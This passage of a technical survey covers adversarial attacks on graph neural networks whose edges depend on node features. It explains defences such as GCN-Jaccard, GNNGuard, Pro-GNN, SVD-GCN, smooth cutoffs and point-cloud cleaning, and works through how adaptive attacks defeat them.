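A gradient attack treats every entry of the feature matrix as independent, but an attacker can only change traffic, and one change in traffic alters several measurements together. For example, adding five 100-byte packets to a flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes raises the packet count to 15 and the total to 5,500 bytes, and lowers the mean packet size from 500 bytes to 367. Packet and byte counts are also easier to increase than to decrease, because the attack still has to deliver its data.

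The changed traffic must still carry out the attack. In their strongest timing test, Pujol-Perich and colleagues added two seconds between packets. That delay might not matter for a slow password-guessing attack, but it would probably make a flooding attack that depends on speed ineffective. Adding separate flows avoids this problem because it leaves the original attack unchanged.

Even the structural experiments only approximate this limit. Venturi and colleagues copied flow records from the test set and replaced the addresses and ports, without sending any packets. A copied record may therefore describe a long exchange with a machine that would never have replied. A single unanswered packet is enough to create a flow record, but its measurements would look quite different from those of a full exchange, and the record might dilute the average less or raise an alarm itself.

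## Filtering edges by feature similarity

An attacker can add false edges to a supplied graph, such as a citation network. To find them, many defences compare the features of the two nodes that each edge joins. They delete or weaken edges between dissimilar nodes and run the graph neural network on the resulting graph. This blocks crude edge attacks, but it also makes the graph depend on node features, so an attacker who can change features gains some control over the edges.

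### Why false edges join dissimilar nodes

A new neighbour shifts the average of a target's neighbourhood features most when its own features are far from that average, so an attacker with a limited number of edge changes gains most from adding dissimilar neighbours. In a citation network, these are usually papers on other topics. Deleting a true edge tends to achieve less because the remaining neighbours still support the correct class.

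Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, examined the changes made by four attacks, including Nettack. All four mostly added edges rather than removing them, and tended to link the target to nodes with different features and labels. In one example on Cora-ML, a version of the Cora citation network, Nettack could change both edges and features. It removed the target's edge to a paper with similar words, added edges to two papers that had no words in common with the target, and changed no features.

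Wu and colleagues explain that attacks favour edges because changing one edge affects every feature in the average, while changing one word affects only one feature. This holds as long as the edges don't depend on the words. If a defence uses words to select edges, changing a single word can add or remove a neighbour's entire message.

*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data: Deep Insights into Attack and Defense* also tests a GCN with trainable edge weights. Nettack had made a GCN misclassify one target node with a confidence of 0.998. After retraining on the same attacked graph with trainable weights, the model classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Most edges between nodes with no words in common had received low weights. The test covered only one node, but it suggested a simpler defence, deleting such edges before training.

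### GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard

That defence is now known as GCN-Jaccard. For two nodes with word sets $U$ and $V$, the Jaccard similarity is the number of shared words divided by the number of words that occur in either set. The defence keeps a supplied edge only if this score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$A'_{ij}=A_{ij}\cdot\mathbf 1\big[J(x_i,x_j)>\epsilon\big],\qquad J=\frac{|U\cap V|}{|U\cup V|}.$$

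Wu and colleagues set $\epsilon=0$, so the filter deletes only edges between nodes that share no words. They attacked 40 nodes in each of two citation networks. After Nettack, an undefended GCN classified 1 of the 40 Cora-ML nodes correctly, and a GCN with the filter classified 24 correctly. On CiteSeer, the numbers were 1 and 31. The filter changed accuracy on clean graphs by at most 0.2 percentage points. None of the attacks took the filter into account.

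GNNGuard, by Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, gives each edge a weight and recomputes it at every layer. It takes the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ between the current features of nodes $u$ and $v$, then divides by the total over $u$'s neighbours:

$$\alpha_{uv}=\frac{N_u}{N_u+1}\cdot\frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w}s_{uw}},\qquad \alpha_{uu}=\frac1{N_u+1},$$

where $N_u$ is the number of neighbours with non-zero similarity. A learned rule then removes edges that look suspicious. To prevent abrupt changes between layers, the final weight mixes the new value with the previous layer's, $\omega^k=\beta\omega^{k-1}+(1-\beta)\hat\alpha^k$, where $\hat\alpha^k$ is the weight after pruning and $\beta$ is learned. This resembles layer-wise rebuilding in DGCNN, except that GNNGuard can't link nodes that the supplied graph leaves unlinked.

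Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard against Nettack on 40 target nodes per dataset. After the attack, a GCN's accuracy on the Cora targets was 25.0% without a defence, 52.5% with GCN-Jaccard and 70.5% with GNNGuard. On CiteSeer it was 17.5%, 43.5% and 72.0%. They say that GNNGuard restores performance to a level comparable to that without an attack, which was 72.1% for CiteSeer. But that figure appears to be accuracy on the ordinary test set. The target nodes were all classified correctly before the attack, so the natural comparison for them is 100%.

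### Pro-GNN

Pro-GNN learns a new graph $S$ together with the network's parameters $\theta$. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, observed that Metattack makes linked nodes less similar and also raises the rank of the adjacency matrix, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. Their objective penalises both:

$$\min_{S,\theta}\ \lVert A-S\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert S\rVert_1+\beta\lVert S\rVert_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X)+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GNN}}(\theta,S,X).$$

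The first term keeps $S$ close to the supplied graph. The next two favour few edges and low rank, where $\lVert S\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $S$. The fourth term makes the graph depend on the features. It equals

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\lVert\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert^2,$$

with $d_i$ the degree of node $i$ in the learned graph, so an edge between dissimilar nodes costs more. The last term is the ordinary training loss. The algorithm alternates between updating $S$ and updating $\theta$. It starts from the attacked graph, but can give weight to pairs that were not linked there.

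Jin and colleagues compared the methods after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent, and includes a version of Pro-GNN without the feature term and a network that ignores all edges.

| Dataset | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | Pro-GNN, no feature term | Pro-GNN | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 60.8 | 56.5 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| CiteSeer | 56.9 | 59.9 | 66.4 | 69.0 | 63.8 |
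| PubMed | 75.5 | 83.7 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 84.1 |

On all three datasets, ignoring the graph worked better than filtering it with GCN-Jaccard. The feature term added 13 percentage points on Cora but almost nothing on PubMed. All these results depend on clean features. Jin and colleagues state this assumption in their problem definition, where the attacker has poisoned the adjacency matrix $A$ but not the node features $X$.

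### Changing an edge by changing a word

Suppose paper $a$ contains the words $\{1,2,3\}$ and paper $b$ contains $\{3,4,5\}$. They share one of five words, so their Jaccard score is 0.2, and GCN-Jaccard with $\epsilon=0$ keeps the true edge between them. If the attacker removes word 3 from $b$, the score falls to 0 and the defence deletes the edge.

The attacker can also protect a false edge. Paper $c$ contains $\{6,7\}$, so it shares no words with $a$ and the defence would delete an edge between them. Adding word 1 to $c$ gives $\{1,6,7\}$ and raises the score from 0 to 0.2, so the defence keeps the edge. The message from $c$ still contains the unrelated words 6 and 7.

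Changing one word can affect several edges. If $a$ has two more neighbours, $\{3,8\}$ and $\{2,9\}$, removing word 3 from $a$ cuts its edges to both $b$ and $\{3,8\}$. If the attacker adds word 6 to $a$ instead, every false edge from $a$ to a paper containing word 6 passes the filter. Either change would use one unit of a budget that counts each changed word or edge as one unit.

Raising the threshold makes it harder for an attacker to keep a false edge from being filtered out, but easier to get a true edge deleted. If two papers have 20 words each and none in common, adding $t$ of one paper's words to the other gives a score of $t/40$. To keep a false edge between them, the attacker must add five words at $\epsilon=0.1$ but only one at $\epsilon=0$. A true edge between two 20-word papers that share four words scores $4/36$, or 0.11. At $\epsilon=0.1$, removing one shared word from one of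 the papers lowers the score to $3/36$, or 0.08, and deletes the edge. At $\epsilon=0$ the attacker would have to remove all four.

An attacker can change GNNGuard's edge weights gradually by altering node features. Suppose a target node has two true neighbours, whose similarities to it are 0.8 and 0.6, and a false neighbour with a similarity of 0.2. If the attacker raises the false neighbour's similarity to 0.8, its weight rises from 0.094 to 0.273, and the combined weight of the true neighbours falls from 0.656 to 0.477. A more similar neighbour usually also sends a less harmful message, which limits the gain. But cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vectors. If the features are continuous and the model doesn't rescale them, multiplying the false neighbour's features by ten makes its message ten times as large without changing its first-layer weight.

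The effect of a feature change also depends on when each defense uses the features. GNNGuard recomputes its weights every time the model runs, so test-time feature changes affect them. Pro-GNN learns $S$ during training, so poisoned features can alter the graph, but later changes can't unless the system learns the graph again. GCN-Jaccard filters edges before training, so later changes can affect which edges it removes only if the deployed system reruns the filter.

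### Graphs built from neighbours' features

Another approach adds a kNN graph built from features. A simple version mixes the two normalised graphs,

$$P=s\,\hat A+(1-s)\,\hat A_{\mathrm{kNN}}(X),$$

with $s$ between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes only edges can't affect the second part, which is why a pure kNN graph was immune to edge attacks in the GARNET experiments. An attacker who changes features can rewire it, and can create edges that were absent from the supplied graph.

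*Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (Zhu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) builds such graphs for networks where linked nodes often belong to different classes. Many true edges in these networks join dissimilar nodes, so a filter like GCN-Jaccard can't tell them from false ones. The paper's model, NSPGNN, instead compares two nodes by their neighbours' features, using the cosine similarity between the nodes' rows of $A^\tau X$, where $\tau=1$ uses direct neighbours and $\tau=2$ uses nodes two steps away.

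NSPGNN builds two graphs, one linking each node to its $k$ most similar nodes and the other linking it to its $k$ least similar. It averages features on the first graph, as a GCN does, and uses $(I-\hat A)XW$ on the second to emphasise how a node differs from its neighbours.

The empirical case for this measure is better than the theoretical one. On the Chameleon network, the nodes' own features did not separate false edges from true ones after two different attacks, but the features collected over one or two steps did. Over five or ten steps, the distinction disappeared again because repeated aggregation made the nodes too alike. The theorem behind NSPGNN is meant to show that attackers prefer pairs with a low similarity $K_{ij}$ between collected features. It writes the change in the attacker's loss as proportional to

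$$-\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j^\top,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the prediction error at node $i$, scaled by its degree. The product $\delta_i\delta_j^\top$ is typically negative for nodes of different classes, so a low $K_{ij}$ doesn't always favour the attacker. The derivation also describes a training step that changes the model's weights, not the addition of an edge.

Using neighbours' features exposes the kNN graphs to edge attacks again. If the features of one node's neighbours sum to $(4,0)$ and those of another node's neighbours sum to $(1,0)$, the cosine similarity between the two sums is 1. Adding an edge from the first node to a node with features $(0,4)$ changes its sum to $(4,4)$ and lowers the similarity to 0.71. Changing one node's features also changes the sums of all its neighbours.

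The graph of least similar nodes is also vulnerable to outliers. If most nodes' collected features point in roughly the same direction, one node whose collected features point in a different direction can be among the $k$ least similar to nearly all of them. An attacker who creates such a node could reach much of the network through it. The threat model for NSPGNN doesn't cover this attack, because it allows changes only to edges.

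### Spectral filters

Spectral filters evaluate edges by their effect on the graph's large-scale patterns. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix $A$ with a low-rank approximation that keeps the matrix's strongest patterns and discards the rest. It relies on the observation that Nettack's changes mostly affect the weaker patterns. Since the approximation uses only $A$, changing the features alone doesn't change the filtered graph.

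A spectral method's edge scores depend on node features if the method computes a vector for each node from its features, builds a kNN graph from these vectors, and scores edges on that graph. An attacker who changes features can then change the scores. Testing such a filter requires recomputing the vectors, the kNN graph and the scores after every attack.

### Attacks designed for the defence

An edge attack computed on an undefended GCN wastes changes on edges that a filter will remove. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) instead designed adaptive attacks with full knowledge of each defence. Before running any experiments, they classified 49 published defences and chose seven popular ones, including GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN and SVD-GCN. Where possible, they also tuned the defences to be more robust without losing accuracy on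 clean graphs.

For each defence they looked for obvious weaknesses, ran a gradient attack, and replaced any component that blocked or destabilised the gradient. They then adjusted the attacker's loss and settings, and scored the result on the intact defence. The necessary changes differed widely:

- GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to break. Edges that the filter removes have zero gradient, so gradient attacks avoid them automatically. Nettack only had to skip them.
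- GNNGuard's reference code removes edges with a cosine similarity below 0.1. The attack had to let gradients reach those edges and increase a small constant to avoid numerical errors.
- SVD-GCN took about three days. The attack weighted each possible edge by how well it would survive the low-rank approximation, which favoured edges to nodes of high degree.
- Pro-GNN required several tricks together. These included dropping the low-rank term while computing the attack, averaging out the effect of random seeds by using several trained models, and starting from changes that had worked on a GCN.

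To compare attacks across budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of changed edges and measured the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a model that ignores edges. These areas were on average 40% smaller under adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from a GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than a well-tuned, undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as it was. Changing 2% of the edges in Cora ML cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

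The attacks got past GCN-Jaccard by adding edges between nodes with at least some words in common. These edges were as likely to join nodes of different classes as the edges used against a GCN, so sharing a word is evidently too weak a test of whether an edge is genuine. Against GNNGuard, the attacks added edges between nodes with very similar features and deleted more edges than usual.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested a cosine version of GCN-Jaccard on a citation network with about 169,000 nodes. This version was somewhat robust to a transferred attack but did slightly worse than the plain GCN under an adaptive one. They used only one random seed for this test.

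In the later benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard was much harder to attack than a GCN. This doesn't contradict the adaptive results, because the benchmark's attackers didn't have the model's parameters, and a filter that stops them can still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Evidence from feature attacks

All the accuracy figures above come from attacks that change only or mostly edges, so they don't measure how well the defences work when the attacker controls the features used for filtering.

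| Defence | What determines the edges | Can feature changes add new edges? | Attacks considered in its design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | Supplied edges and shared words | No | Edge and feature changes, unaware of the filter |
| GNNGuard | Supplied edges and similarity at each layer | No | Edge changes |
| Pro-GNN | Supplied edges, rank, features and training loss | Yes, before training | Edge changes with clean features |
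| NSPGNN | Similarity of neighbours' features | Yes | Edge changes |
| SVD-GCN | Low-rank pattern of supplied edges | No | Nettack, which mostly changes edges |

The most direct evidence on features comes from SVD-GCN, which also applies a low-rank approximation to the feature matrix. In preliminary experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that it did not considerably outperform an undefended GCN, even against feature attacks that were not designed to defeat it. They didn't pursue feature attacks further because six of their seven defences aren't designed to resist them. They also left joint attacks on features and edges for later, partly because it is unclear how to weigh the two kinds of change in one budget.

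A feature attack on these filters needs the methods for computing gradients through discrete neighbour choices. In GCN-Jaccard, a removed edge has zero gradient, which helps an edge attacker by steering the search towards edges that survive the filter, but misleads a feature attacker because the gradient doesn't show that adding a word would restore the edge. GNNGuard poses a similar problem. Its reference code excludes the similarity computation from backpropagation during training, so an attack that reuses this code unchanged would treat the edge weights as constants. A low success rate for such a frozen-graph attack could be due to gradient masking.

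Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest using label propagation in future tests as a baseline that feature attacks can't affect. This works on a supplied graph but not on a similarity graph, because poisoned features change the similarity graph's edges.

### When filtering still helps

Whether a filter is worth using depends on how easily the attacker can change edges and words. Suppose changing an edge takes 1 unit of effort and changing a word takes $c$. An attacker who wants to give a target $m$ false neighbours that share no words with it needs $m$ units without GCN-Jaccard. The filter raises this to $m+c$ if one added word makes the target resemble all of them, and to as much as $m+mc$ if each needs its own word. But if $m$ true edges all depend on the same word in the target's text to pass the filter, the attacker can delete them by changing that word, which takes $c$ units instead of $m$.

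If words are hard to change, the filter mainly makes false edges harder to use. This helps in the bank example, where the fraudster can easily fake transactions but can't alter verified customer records. The features must also help to identify true edges. A customer's age, for example, may be hard to change but reveal little about whom they pay. If words are easy to change and the supplied edges are secure, the filter lets an attacker who can't change the edges directly delete them by changing words.

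Filtering edges by feature similarity adds little when the graph was already built from the same features. Applying a stricter distance limit to a threshold graph produces another threshold graph with a smaller radius. In a kNN graph, a distance limit does have an effect, because it stops a very distant node from replacing a neighbour that has moved away. However, an attacker can then isolate a target by moving its neighbours out of range, which an ordinary kNN graph prevents.

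A filter can add more protection if it uses information that the attacker doesn't control. For example, a system could build edges between scanned points by position, then check them against colour measurements from a separate camera. An attacker could still remove true edges by moving points, but a false edge would pass the check only if the attacker found points with matching colours or also tampered with the camera data.

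## Smooth edges, input cleaning and adversarial training

A defender can design the graph builder so that edge weights change gradually with the features, clean the features before the builder runs, or train the network on attacked features and the edges they produce, instead of filtering edges after the graph is built.

### Edges that fade out

Models of molecules and materials often use a cosine cutoff in place of a hard threshold. For two nodes at distance $d$ and a cutoff radius $r$, the edge weight is

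$$s(d)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\pi d/r)\big) & d<r\\[2pt] 0 & d\ge r.\end{cases}$$

At $d=r$ the cosine is $-1$, so the weight reaches zero where the edge disappears. The slope, $-\frac{\pi}{2r}\sin(\pi d/r)$, is also zero there, so a node that comes within the radius starts with no influence and gains it gradually.

Oerder and Hamaekers (2026), in *Flexible Cutoff Learning*, explain that models of this kind typically require both the value and at least the first derivative to vanish at the cutoff. They give a common polynomial alternative with $x=d/r$ and a chosen power $p$:

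$$s=1-\tfrac{(p+1)(p+2)}{2}x^p+p(p+2)x^{p+1}-\tfrac{p(p+1)}{2}x^{p+2}.$$

Its second derivative is also zero at the cutoff, whereas that of the cosine version jumps there from $\pi^2/(2r^2)$ to zero. Their software builds the neighbour list before the model runs and holds it constant while computing gradients. This would hide the effect of edge changes if the threshold were hard, but with a smooth cutoff the gradient is exact because a pair at the cutoff has zero weight and zero slope.

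The rest of the layer can reintroduce the jump. Suppose the messages that reach a target add up to 6 and the layer divides by the number of nodes, initially three. When a fourth node crosses the cutoff with weight zero, the sum is still 6 but the count is now four, so the result drops from 2 to 1.5. Dividing by the sum of the weights avoids this, provided the target also counts itself with a fixed weight. Otherwise, a single remaining neighbour with feature $x_j$ and weight $w$ contributes $wx_j/w=x_j$ however small $w$ becomes, and this contribution disappears abruptly when $w$ reaches zero.

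Attention layers have a similar problem. They give neighbour $j$ a share proportional to $e^{a_{ij}}$, where $a_{ij}$ is a learned score. This exponential is positive however far away $j$ is, so the share jumps when the edge to $j$ appears or disappears. Multiplying each exponential by $s(d_{ij})$ before computing the shares removes the jump.

### Energy surfaces and nearest neighbours

In an atomistic model, the positions of the atoms determine the edges, and a jump in the output causes errors even without an attacker. The model predicts an energy $E$, and the force on atom $i$ is $-\partial E/\partial x_i$. If the energy jumps when an edge appears or disappears, the computed force does not include the jump, so a simulated molecule that crosses it gains or loses energy with no physical cause.

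Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Design*, studied this in a model that uses a kNN graph. A cutoff function with a fixed radius can't smooth such a graph, because each atom's cut-off moves with the atoms. Their method, Diff-kNN, instead gives each neighbour a soft rank, which counts how many others are closer:

$$R_{ij}=\sum_{j'}\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{d_{ij}-d_{ij'}}{d_0}\right),\qquad A_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{f^2}{1-f^2}\right),\quad f=\frac{R_{ij}}{k}.$$

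A neighbour's weight falls to zero as its rank reaches $k$. With $k=20$ and clearly separated distances, the tenth neighbour has a weight of 0.75, the fifteenth 0.33 and the twentieth almost zero. When another atom moves closer and pushes a neighbour down the ranking, that neighbour's weight decreases gradually before it leaves the list. A second term can also limit the distance, so that a remote atom isn't included just because few atoms are closer.

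Liu and colleagues measured roughness in two ways, and lower is better for both. Energy drift is the change in total energy during a simulation that should conserve it. To compute the force smoothness deviation (FSD), they stretched and compressed one bond in each of 485 molecules. FSD is the largest difference between the relative rates at which the predicted and reference forces change with bond length. The reference forces come from density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical method.

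| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Energy drift (meV/atom) | FSD (1/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard kNN | 3.01 | 19.10 | 105 |
| Diff-kNN | 3.02 | 0.678 | 97.4 |
| Diff-kNN with smoother layers | 2.94 | 0.708 | 43.2 |
| MACE | 14.3 | 0.691 | 62.1 |
| GemNet-T | 7.11 | 110.6 | 33.8 |

Diff-kNN cut the energy drift by a factor of 28 with almost no change in force error, but it lowered the FSD by only 7%. Most of the remaining roughness came from inside the network. Encoding distances with wider, overlapping curves and making attention respond less sharply to its scores cut the FSD by more than half. GemNet-T, one of the two comparison models, had the lowest FSD but by far the largest energy drift, which confirms that the two measures capture different things. Liu and colleagues' largest model was more accurate than their smallest but had a higher FSD (97.4 against 80.2).

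They also simulated molecules at high temperatures and recorded sudden jumps in kinetic energy, which indicate false forces. At 2,000 K the smoother layers reduced the average largest jump from 9,734 to 490 degrees, but at 5,000 K they reduced it only from 597 to 514. The test covered three versions of one architecture. Neither this test nor the bond scans measure robustness to an attacker, because no one chose the atoms' movements to cause the most harm.

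### Steep slopes and usable gradients

Removing a jump limits the damage from a very small feature change, but the output can still change quickly. The cosine cutoff is steepest at $d=r/2$, where its slope is $\pi/(2r)$. To keep most edges at full weight, a designer can confine the fade to a band of width $b$ just inside the radius. The steepest slope is then $\pi/(2b)$, and an attacker who can move a node by $b$ can switch an edge fully on or off. Smoothing therefore protects the network only if the band is wide compared with the attacker's budget.

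In the seven-node example, replacing the hard threshold at 0.5 with the cosine cutoff gives the target a weighted mean of 0.976, with the target's own weight set to 1. Moving the target from 1.0 to 1.12 raises this mean to 1.189, just below the decision boundary of 1.2. The cosine cutoff removes the jump, but the output still flips after a move of about 0.127, only about a quarter further than the move of just over 0.10 needed with the hard threshold.

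The smooth version is also easier to attack with gradients. At the starting point, the mean rises by 1.92 per unit of movement, and 1.03 of that comes from changing edge weights. On the hard graph, the edges contribute nothing to the gradient. The attacker can differentiate the deployed smooth model directly, without a sigmoid substitute. The gradient still omits pairs beyond the radius, such as the target and the node at 1.6, so random restarts remain useful.

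Usable gradients make the defender's tests more reliable. If a gradient attack fails on a graph with smooth edges, gradient masking in the graph builder is less likely to be the reason than it would be with hard edges.

### Finding positions where the model is wrong

A smooth atomistic model also lets researchers search for positions at which it performs badly. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, use the tools of adversarial attack for this purpose. They train a committee of networks on the same task and treat disagreement among the predicted forces as a measure of uncertainty, $\sigma_F^2$. They then move the atoms by gradient ascent to maximise

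$$\exp\left(-\frac{\bar E(X+\delta)}{kT}\right)\sigma_F^2(X+\delta),$$

where $\bar E$ is the committee's average predicted energy, $T$ a chosen temperature and $k$ the Boltzmann constant. The exponential steers the search away from positions with such high energy that a real molecule would hardly ever reach them.

Changing an image slightly should leave its label the same, so an attacker can count any new label as an error. Moving atoms, however, changes the true energy, so Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues calculate the true energy and forces at each new position, add the result to the training data, retrain the committee and repeat. The search is meant to find useful training examples that an ordinary simulation would rarely reach, not to defend against a real attacker.

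The ammonia experiment started with 78 geometries and added 30 per round. None of the simulations run with the first committee were stable, but 83% of those run with the third were, compared with 63% for a committee trained on random distortions. This improvement can't come from handling edge changes, because ammonia's four atoms stay well within the model's 5 Å cutoff, so every atom keeps its links to all the others.

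Maximising uncertainty does not control how large the model's error is at the positions found. Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks* that a committee's raw disagreement significantly underestimates its error. Their method, CAGO, first fits a correction $\sigma_{\mathrm{cal}}=a\hat\sigma^b$ to known errors. It then moves the atoms until each atom's corrected uncertainty is close to a target $\tau$, by minimising $\sum_i(\sigma_{\mathrm{cal},i}-\tau)^2$. The real errors were close to the target with the correction and about twice as large without it. The calibration held for errors up to about 200 meV/Å.

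Cezar and colleagues trained models of liquid water starting from a single structure. All the Allegro models ran stably with about 80 training structures. DeePMD, an older design, needed about 220 structures for a target of 200 meV/Å and 350 for a target of 100 meV/Å. CAGO estimates its gradients by moving atoms slightly and running the models again, so it doesn't need a differentiable builder.

### Limits on the layers

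Smoothing the function that builds edges from node features limits how fast the edges change as the features change. Another approach limits each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can amplify a change in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants.

Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, apply this idea to feature attacks on a GCN. They define vulnerability as the probability that a change within budget $\epsilon$ shifts the output by more than $\sigma$. For one way of measuring the output, their bound is

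$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\prod_{l=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert_\infty\;\max_u\hat w_u,$$

where $\hat w_u$ sums the normalised walks of length $L-1$ that start at node $u$. Smaller weights lower the bound, and so does a sparser graph, because a change has fewer routes along which to spread.

Their model, GCORN, keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, so that they rotate feature vectors without stretching them. During each forward pass in training it repeats the step

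$$W\leftarrow W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^\top W)\big),$$

or a more accurate version with further terms. For a single weight of 0.8, one step gives 0.944 and the next 0.995. The cost grows with the cube of the number of internal features but doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

| Dataset | GCN under a gradient feature attack | Best other defence | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 54.1% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
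| CiteSeer | 52.3% | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| PubMed | 66.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| CS (co-authors) | 71.3% | 77.3% | 79.6% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 67.5% | 67.6% | 68.1% |

The theorem explains these gains only loosely. Orthonormal weights limit the Euclidean length of the output, but the bound uses $\lVert W\rVert_\infty$, the largest sum of absolute values in a row. For a $16 \times 16$ orthonormal matrix, that sum can be as high as 4.

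Both the theorem and the experiments hold the edges constant under a feature attack. Abbahaddou and colleagues treat changes to the graph in a separate theorem with its own measure of distance, and also describe a bound for simultaneous changes. Neither step connects the size of a feature change to the edges that it causes. For one GCN layer with orthonormal weights, leaving out ReLU, that connection appears in the second term of

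$$\lVert \hat A_\delta(X+\delta)W-\hat AXW\rVert\le\lVert\delta\rVert+\lVert\hat A_\delta-\hat A\rVert\,\lVert X\rVert.$$

With a hard builder, this term can't be bounded by a constant times $\lVert\delta\rVert$, because a tiny change in the features may flip an edge. The seven-node model meets GCORN's condition because its only weight is 1, yet its mean still jumps as the target passes 1.10. With a smooth builder, the change in $\hat A$ is at most some constant $K_A$ times $\lVert\delta\rVert$, and the total is at most $(1+K_A\lVert X\rVert)\lVert\delta\rVert$. Restricting the layers therefore protects a feature-dependent graph only if the builder's slopes are also limited.

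### Cleaning a point cloud

Input cleaning tries to undo the attacker's changes to the node features before the edges are built, without changing the network or the edge builder. If it restores the original features, it also restores the original edges.

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes any point whose average distance to its nearest neighbours is too far above the average for the whole cloud. DUP-Net, a defence from 2018, applies SOR and then uses a network called PU-Net to add points and fill in the surface. IF-Defense uses a neural network to fit a surface to the attacked cloud and moves the points to match it, running a separate optimisation for every shape.

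*APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to correct the position of each point. The network takes the point's nearest neighbours and the overall shape as input, and outputs an offset to add to the point's coordinates. Training uses pairs of clean and attacked shapes, and the loss favours the correct class, a small distance between the cleaned and original surfaces, and similar internal features in the classifier. APC computes nearest neighbours from the attacked coordinates, so an attacker can change the edges it uses as well as those the classifier uses.

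Jung and colleagues compared defences under eleven attacks. The table gives DGCNN's accuracy on ModelNet40 in per cent. The KNN attack penalises points that are far from their neighbours, so its adversarial points are hard to remove as outliers.

| Defence | No attack | Average of 11 attacks | KNN attack | AdvPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1 | 14.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Random removal of points | 79.3 | 54.3 | 29.9 | 28.7 |
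| SOR | 87.5 | 69.6 | 31.7 | 41.2 |
| DUP-Net | 54.2 | 42.2 | 34.7 | 30.3 |
| IF-Defense | 86.9 | 81.4 | 70.3 | 75.0 |
| Adversarial training | 88.8 | 77.6 | 51.9 | 62.3 |
| APC | 87.4 | 83.4 | 77.3 | 76.7 |

DUP-Net lowers DGCNN's accuracy on clean shapes by 36 percentage points but PointNet's by only 2. Random removal lowers them by 11 and 1.5 percentage points. This is probably because both defences change the density of the point cloud. DGCNN gives each point 20 neighbours, which cover a smaller patch of surface after a defence adds points and a larger one after it removes them. PointNet does not use neighbour lists. A defence tested only on PointNet may therefore be unsuitable for a network that builds a graph.

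APC has the best average, but it was trained on three of the eleven attacks. On the other eight it averages 84.7%, only slightly above IF-Defense's 84.0%. APC is much faster, taking 0.002 seconds per shape compared with 0.3 for DUP-Net and 3.2 for IF-Defense. It also works better on the real scans of ScanObjectNN, where surface reconstruction fails badly. IF-Defense lowers DGCNN's accuracy on clean scans from 87.4% to 53.2%, while with APC it is 87.8%.

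### Attacks through the cleaner

Jung and colleagues describe their attacks as the most challenging setting because the attacker has full access to the classifier. The attacker computes the change on that classifier, however, and the cleaner then processes the finished shape. An attacker who also knows the cleaner $c$ can instead solve

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal B}\ \mathcal L\big(f(c(X+\delta),\,A(c(X+\delta))),\,y\big).$$

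The optimised attack then includes whatever change survives the cleaning. Most of APC's cleaning is easy to differentiate because an ordinary neural network produces its counter-moves. For the initial outlier removal and the choice of neighbours, the attacker can either use differentiable substitutes or recompute both at every step and follow the gradient through the remaining points.

*DUP-Net* (2018) argues that its defence can't be differentiated and that this makes further attacks difficult. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) reports an adaptive attack against this defence that succeeded on every shape. It used Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest change that produces an error. Without an attack, accuracy was 86.3% with DUP-Net and 88.3% for PointNet alone, so the defence lowered it by only 2 percentage points.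 The 2020 paper concludes that input transformations of this kind offer no true robustness in point-cloud classification.

The experiment measured the 100% success rate on PointNet, not DGCNN. An attack on a DGCNN with input cleaning has to handle discrete choices made by both the cleaner and the classifier's graph builders. Either set of choices can make the gradient misleading, so a low success rate could again be due to gradient masking. The high averages for IF-Defense and APC show that they undo attacks computed on the classifier alone, but not how well either would work against an attacker who includes the cleaner in the calculation.

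### Training on rebuilt graphs

With a feature-dependent graph, adversarial training chooses the network's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal B}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta,\,A(X+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is a rebuilt-graph attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the perturbed input. In atomistic work the target would also have to change from $y$ to the true energy at $X+\delta$, so Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues recalculate the energy.

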